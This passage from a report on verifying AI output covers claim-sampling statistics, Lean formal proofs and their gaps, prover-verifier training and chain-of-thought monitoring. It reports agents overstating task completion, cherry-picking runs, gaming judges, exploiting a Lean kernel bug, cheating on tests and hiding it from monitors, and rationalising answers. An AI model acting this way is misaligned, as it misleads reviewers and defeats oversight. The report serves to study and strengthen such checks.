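The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. For unfaithful claims, FaithDetector's precision was 90.93% and its recall 86.98%, which gives an F1 of 88.91%. For faithful claims, its F1 was 97.21%. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 93.06%, so it weights both classes equally even though faithful claims were almost four times as common.

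FaithDetector missed 63 unfaithful claims, compared with 195 for the plain request, and raised about half as many false alarms. These counts are more useful to a reviewer than the 13-point gap in macro-F1. The improvement is large for a change of method rather than model, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the method produced it.

One false alarm concerned a report that installing a program's components had created a certain file. The annotators accepted the claim because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked at the file afterwards. The annotators' rules therefore affect the score, and the same team wrote the rules, labelled the claims and built the detector. All the reports also came from one collection of public coding projects, so the detector may do worse on private company code.

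### Supplying tests and their output

For software, an agent can supply the tests it ran, their full output and the version it tested. This is stronger evidence than a statement that all tests passed, because a reviewer can rerun the tests. But the tests may be too weak to support the claim. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes. Two tests of this passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. Neither test covered a table that already had a certain kind of key, and for such tables the program stopped before adding the indexes.

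A reviewer can catch some weak tests by running them on the version before the change, because a test meant to show that a fix works should fail without the fix. This would have exposed the unused rewrite that Greenblatt described, where the existing tests passed because the program still ran the old code. It wouldn't have caught the missing indexes if the tests failed on the old version for some other reason. To catch those, the reviewer has to compare the tests with the conditions listed in the original request.

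### How many claims to check

A person may not have time to check every claim. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations. Checking a random sample of claims can reveal that errors are common in a document, but it often misses a few isolated ones.

Suppose a report has 40 citations, two of them false, and a reviewer checks 10 at random. The chance that the first false citation is among the 30 unchecked ones is 30/40. If it is, the chance that the second is also unchecked is 29/39. The reviewer therefore misses both with probability (30/40) × (29/39), or 56%, and finds at least one 44% of the time.

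| Citations checked (of 40) | Chance of finding an error if 2 are false | Chance of finding an error if 8 are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 69% |
| 10 | 44% | 92% |
| 20 | 76% | 99.8% |
| 27 | 90% | over 99.9% |

The table's figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every false citation they check. That is realistic when the source doesn't exist, but not when a real source subtly fails to support the claim. If a reviewer recognises only 70% of the false citations they check, the chance of finding at least one of two in a sample of 10 falls from 44% to 32%.

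The reviewer should also choose the sample, because an author could otherwise offer the best-supported claims. It makes sense to start with the claims the decision depends on and then sample randomly from the rest. In the checkout report, the 24% figure matters more than the number of complaints the agent read. If the random sample includes even one invented source, the reviewer has good reason to check all the other sources.

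### Where attached evidence fails

A report can mislead even when every claim in it is true and traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a 2026 study in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning this only in passing or not at all. The results came from real runs, but little of the claimed improvement remained once the researchers removed selection that went beyond the task's rules.

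Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a method that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed. The chance that at least one appears to succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A link to the apparently successful run wouldn't show the other attempts, but a complete list of runs from the log would.

Omissions are harder to catch because there is no claim to attach evidence to. A summary of a witness's testimony can cite a passage for every sentence and still leave out an answer that hurts the client. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore aims to show reviewers possible omissions as well as unsupported claims. Finding omissions means starting with the important facts in the testimony and checking whether the summary includes them. Someone must first decide which facts are important, which may take nearly as much effort as writing the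 summary.

Strict checking of claims may encourage omissions. If developers penalise a model for each false claim, it can improve its score by claiming less. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported adding an explanatory label to seven places in a program, but one of them still lacked it. A good correction would report the six labelled places and flag the missing one. Withdrawing the whole claim would also avoid the error, but it would hide the work the agent had done. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing graders on an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report of the same work. All three should get the same score for the work, but only the accurate report should get full marks for reporting.

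Links, test results and check marks can make a report look reliable even if nobody opens the links, and people already trust longer explanations more without getting better at spotting errors. Yang and colleagues note that their proposals for more detailed reports still need testing on the people who receive them. A useful trial would give reviewers the same flawed report with no evidence, with relevant evidence, or with genuine links to irrelevant passages. If reviewers found no more flaws with relevant evidence than without it, or became more willing to accept the report with irrelevant links, the evidence would only be making the report look reliable.

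Training can make this worse. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what software tools would return to an agent. It learned to add assurances of success to the predicted results, which raised an AI judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. An agent trained against FaithDetector could similarly learn which kinds of false claims the detector misses. Reviewers would then see fewer warnings even if the reports were no more honest.

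## Making the reasoning itself checkable

Attached evidence can show that a figure comes from the right file or that a cited case exists, but not that the conclusion follows. To check that, someone has to work through the reasoning. Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee, because a program checks every step. Where nobody can write a formal proof, developers can train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. The visible reasoning that many models write before they answer is the weakest evidence.

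### What a proof checker verifies

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does the final check and rejects a step that doesn't follow, however well the accompanying paper reads.

Formal proofs used to take a lot of work. Hales estimates that formally proving the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can now verify their own results.

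But the kernel only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check that this statement and its definitions say what the author meant. Here is a complete theorem that Lean accepts:

```
theorem large (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n % 2 = 1) (h₂ : n % 4 = 0) :
    n > 1000000 := by omega
```

The theorem states that if a whole number n is odd and divisible by 4, then n is greater than a million. Its last word calls a routine for whole-number arithmetic, which finds the proof. No odd number is divisible by 4, so the theorem has no counterexamples and is true by the rules of logic. It would be just as easy to prove from the same assumptions that n is less than ten.

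The conflict is obvious here, but in a long formalisation the two assumptions could be in different files, inside definitions that look harmless. A reviewer can test for this by asking for one example that meets all the assumptions. If nobody can produce one, the theorem may not apply to anything.

Other misstatements make a theorem false instead of empty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so any attempt to prove it will fail and the author is likely to notice. If a misstatement makes a theorem too easy instead, the proof can still succeed, so the author gets no such warning.

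This difference matters for a recent proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions, and it considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

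### When the Lean code and the paper differ

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

In about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code only covers a corollary. OpenAI published the code alongside the paper without claiming that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

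Even when the formal theorem is the right one, its proof may differ from the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a written proof that wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression equals 1 but this factorisation equals −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT replaced this with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof.

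The theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, but the written argument is wrong. A reader who knew only that the result had passed Lean would have no reason to suspect the error.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. At one point, OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify it. The differences don't cast doubt on the final theorem, because the weaker estimates were enough for Lean to accept it, but they matter to anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate step from the paper.

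Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always translate mathematical text faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that translations of ordinary papers usually go wrong. A person can also check a particular translation against its source.

People can also disagree about whether a correctly stated theorem answers the question they cared about, and Lean can't settle that. OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations can break down when an external force acts on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for a million-dollar prize, but only through "a controversial loophole".

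### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

The method works best when the statement is short and the proof is long. A good example is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI's AI disproved on 24 November 2026.

The conjecture is about polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. On a cube, you can walk from any corner to any other along at most three edges. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that for any polytope, the number of faces minus the number of dimensions is always enough edges. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, so this limit is also three. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only about 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions, such as their product squared, might always be enough.

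The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false because the shortest route can grow faster than any polynomial. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that tried without success to prove or disprove the conjecture.

The disproof is 57 pages long, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, hadn't read it when she wrote *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, but she believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. An AI told her that the smallest shape in the construction has around 10^(10^19) dimensions, so drawing it wouldn't have helped her check the result.

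Huiberts relied on a check that doesn't depend on how polished the work looks, whereas people in the earlier cases accepted work because it looked right or because they trusted the author. Someone still has to confirm that the formal definitions of a polytope, a face and a path are the usual ones, but that takes far less effort than following 57 pages of new mathematics.

### Errors in the checker

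A proof checker is a program that can have bugs, and an AI system under pressure to get a proof accepted may find them. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The proof checker Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the part that verifies proofs. Lean's developers published a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug.

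The false proof had also passed Nanoda, an independently written kernel. Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that independent checking is overrated, and writes that he knows of no case where a second checker caught an error that the first had missed. But de Moura points out that the proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. Nanoda's had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of Nanoda should have rejected the proof. The episode is a reason to use several checkers and keep them up to date.

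*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, one of four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, as long as standard set theory is consistent. It rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the compiler that turns the kernel into machine instructions. To reduce that risk, an engineer used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

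### Verified code

Con-leche is an example of verified code, meaning a program with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Such a proof covers every possible input, not just the ones someone tests. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, a wrong program could pass a few simple tests, but no one could have proved that it gave the right output for every input.

The specification can still be wrong. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

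Verification has worked for software with precise requirements. In 2009, a team in Australia verified seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs and found errors in every compiler. The errors in CompCert, a largely verified compiler, were outside the verified parts.

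AI makes it practical to verify parts of ordinary software too. In *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing*, Yamashita (2026) modelled the integer arithmetic of the programming language Clojure in Lean and searched for inputs that broke it. For larger components, he ran the same operations in Clojure and in another library and compared the results. He found 17 bugs that he couldn't find in Clojure's public records. The Lean part covered only small functions, and it checked a model of the code, so an error in the model could have hidden a bug in the code itself.

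Many requests to coding agents come without a precise specification, and some, such as "Make the checkout page less confusing," have no formal meaning. The developer with the missing database tables could have specified that every table must exist after the server starts, but proving this would also have required a formal model of the database and the server, so it was much easier to restart the server and check.

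### Training models to write for a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wanted solutions in ordinary language that a much weaker model, or a person in a hurry, could check. They first found that training a model only to get right answers made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them as when judging solutions from a less heavily trained model.

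The researchers then set up a game on grade-school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, scored how likely a solution was to be correct. A stronger model wrote solutions in one of two roles. The helpful author earned a high reward for a correct solution that convinced the verifier, and the misleading author earned one for an *incorrect* solution that convinced it. Each round had two steps:

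1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using the known answers and examples from both authors in earlier rounds.
2. Both authors trained against the updated verifier.

Suppose the verifier misses a wrong total at the end of a tidy calculation. The misleading author's solutions that use this trick score highly in this round, but in the next round they become training examples labelled incorrect. The trick then stops working, and the misleading author has to find a subtler one. The helpful author has to write solutions that still convince a verifier trained on many such tricks.

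Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People, who had less than a minute per solution, became more accurate at judging the helpful author's solutions and less accurate at judging the misleading author's. So training against a small model made honest solutions easier for people to check, but it also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. A developer would need to keep that model away from users.

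The main drawback was that the helpful author's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. It may be worth accepting where an undetected error would be serious, but not where a program can check the answer anyway.

Both this experiment and the RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for convincing a judge. This one had a better outcome because the helpful author earned little for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer, and the verifier kept learning from known answers. But nobody has an answer key for a policy report or a legal brief, so a developer would have to hope that clear writing learned on mathematics carries over to such work.

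*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to full written proofs, which can't be judged by the final answer alone. Experts graded proofs, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict the grades and list the faults. But a verifier can give a bad proof the right grade while listing a fault that isn't there, as AI reviewers sometimes do. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real, and used its ratings to train the verifier. The second model's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades were no less accurate.

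The proof-writing model also had to grade its own work, and it received a higher reward for admitting a fault than for falsely claiming that a proof was complete. Greenblatt suspects that the opposite incentive causes apparent-success-seeking. Given a lot of computation, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Other models have since done better, but the result showed that a model can learn to write checkable proofs without becoming weak at mathematics.

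*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other learns to rewrite those solutions in a form the verifier can check, while keeping the same answer. This has the same drawback as translation into Lean. If the first model reached a right answer by a bad argument, the second may supply a good one. The reviewer then gets a sound reason to accept the answer, but learns nothing about how the first model reasoned.

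### Visible reasoning as evidence

Visible reasoning needs no extra training or formal language, and it can reveal mistakes that are not visible in a short answer. In the violin example, the model correctly answered "down", and only its written steps showed that it had confused amplitude with frequency.

Reading an agent's reasoning can also reveal that it cheated. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one AI model to monitor another that sometimes made tests pass without solving the programming task. The monitor caught 95% of these cases when it could read the agent's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. The agent often stated in its reasoning that it planned to cheat.

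A model's written reasoning is worth taking seriously partly because the model may need it. If a calculation is too long to do in one go, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them. Researchers can test this by changing a step and letting the model continue. If a solution adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 41, they might change the total to 31. If the final answer changes too, the written total influenced it. If the model still answers 41, it either noticed the error or never relied on that step. Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran tests like this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and found that the influence of the written steps varied greatly between tasks.

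A model can also write an argument to fit an answer it already has. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a problem it couldn't work out. A user asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times this is 4. The trace showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by five. The true cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.

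The written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, and the multiplication was correct. A reviewer with a calculator would have found that the cosine was wrong, but not where it came from. Not knowing the source matters when the reviewer relies on the reasoning to check other things, such as whether the model copied an answer or skipped part of the job.

Models' written reasoning often omits things that influenced their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the rates are out of date, but the experiment shows that a lack of suspicious text in the reasoning is poor evidence that nothing suspicious happened.

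Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Baker and colleagues had earlier penalised an agent deliberately for writing about cheating, and it learned to cheat without writing about it.

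This conflicts with the previous method. Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check improves the text a reviewer reads, but applying the same training to the model's private reasoning can remove the evidence of what went wrong. A developer could train only the final solution, although habits the model learns there may spread to its private reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Even when a model writes out its reasoning, users may not see it. For example, OpenAI showed users only a summary written by another model when it released its first reasoning model in 2024.

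### Cost, scope and remaining trust

| Method | Cost | Where it works | What a reviewer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Low for many papers with current AI, but large projects need powerful computers and long definitions need expert reading | Mathematics and programs with an exact specification | The statement, the definitions and the checking software |
| Training for a weaker checker | Extra training and some loss of accuracy | Tested mainly on mathematics with known answers or expert grades | That the checker can recognise errors in this kind of work |
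| Visible reasoning | Little beyond the time to read it | Any task where the model writes out its steps | That the text is complete and that training hasn't taught the model to hide faults |

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee but applies to the narrowest range of work. It removes the need to trust the author, so it doesn't matter whether the AI was careless or deliberately misleading. The other two methods still depend on someone noticing a bad step, and nobody has tested whether either one helps people find more errors in long professional reports.

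Sometimes the stronger check can cover only part of a document. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a simple verified program could have determined whether a claim filed on a given date met a two-year deadline. But the parties disputed whether the airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline, and answering that required reading the treaty and the cases.
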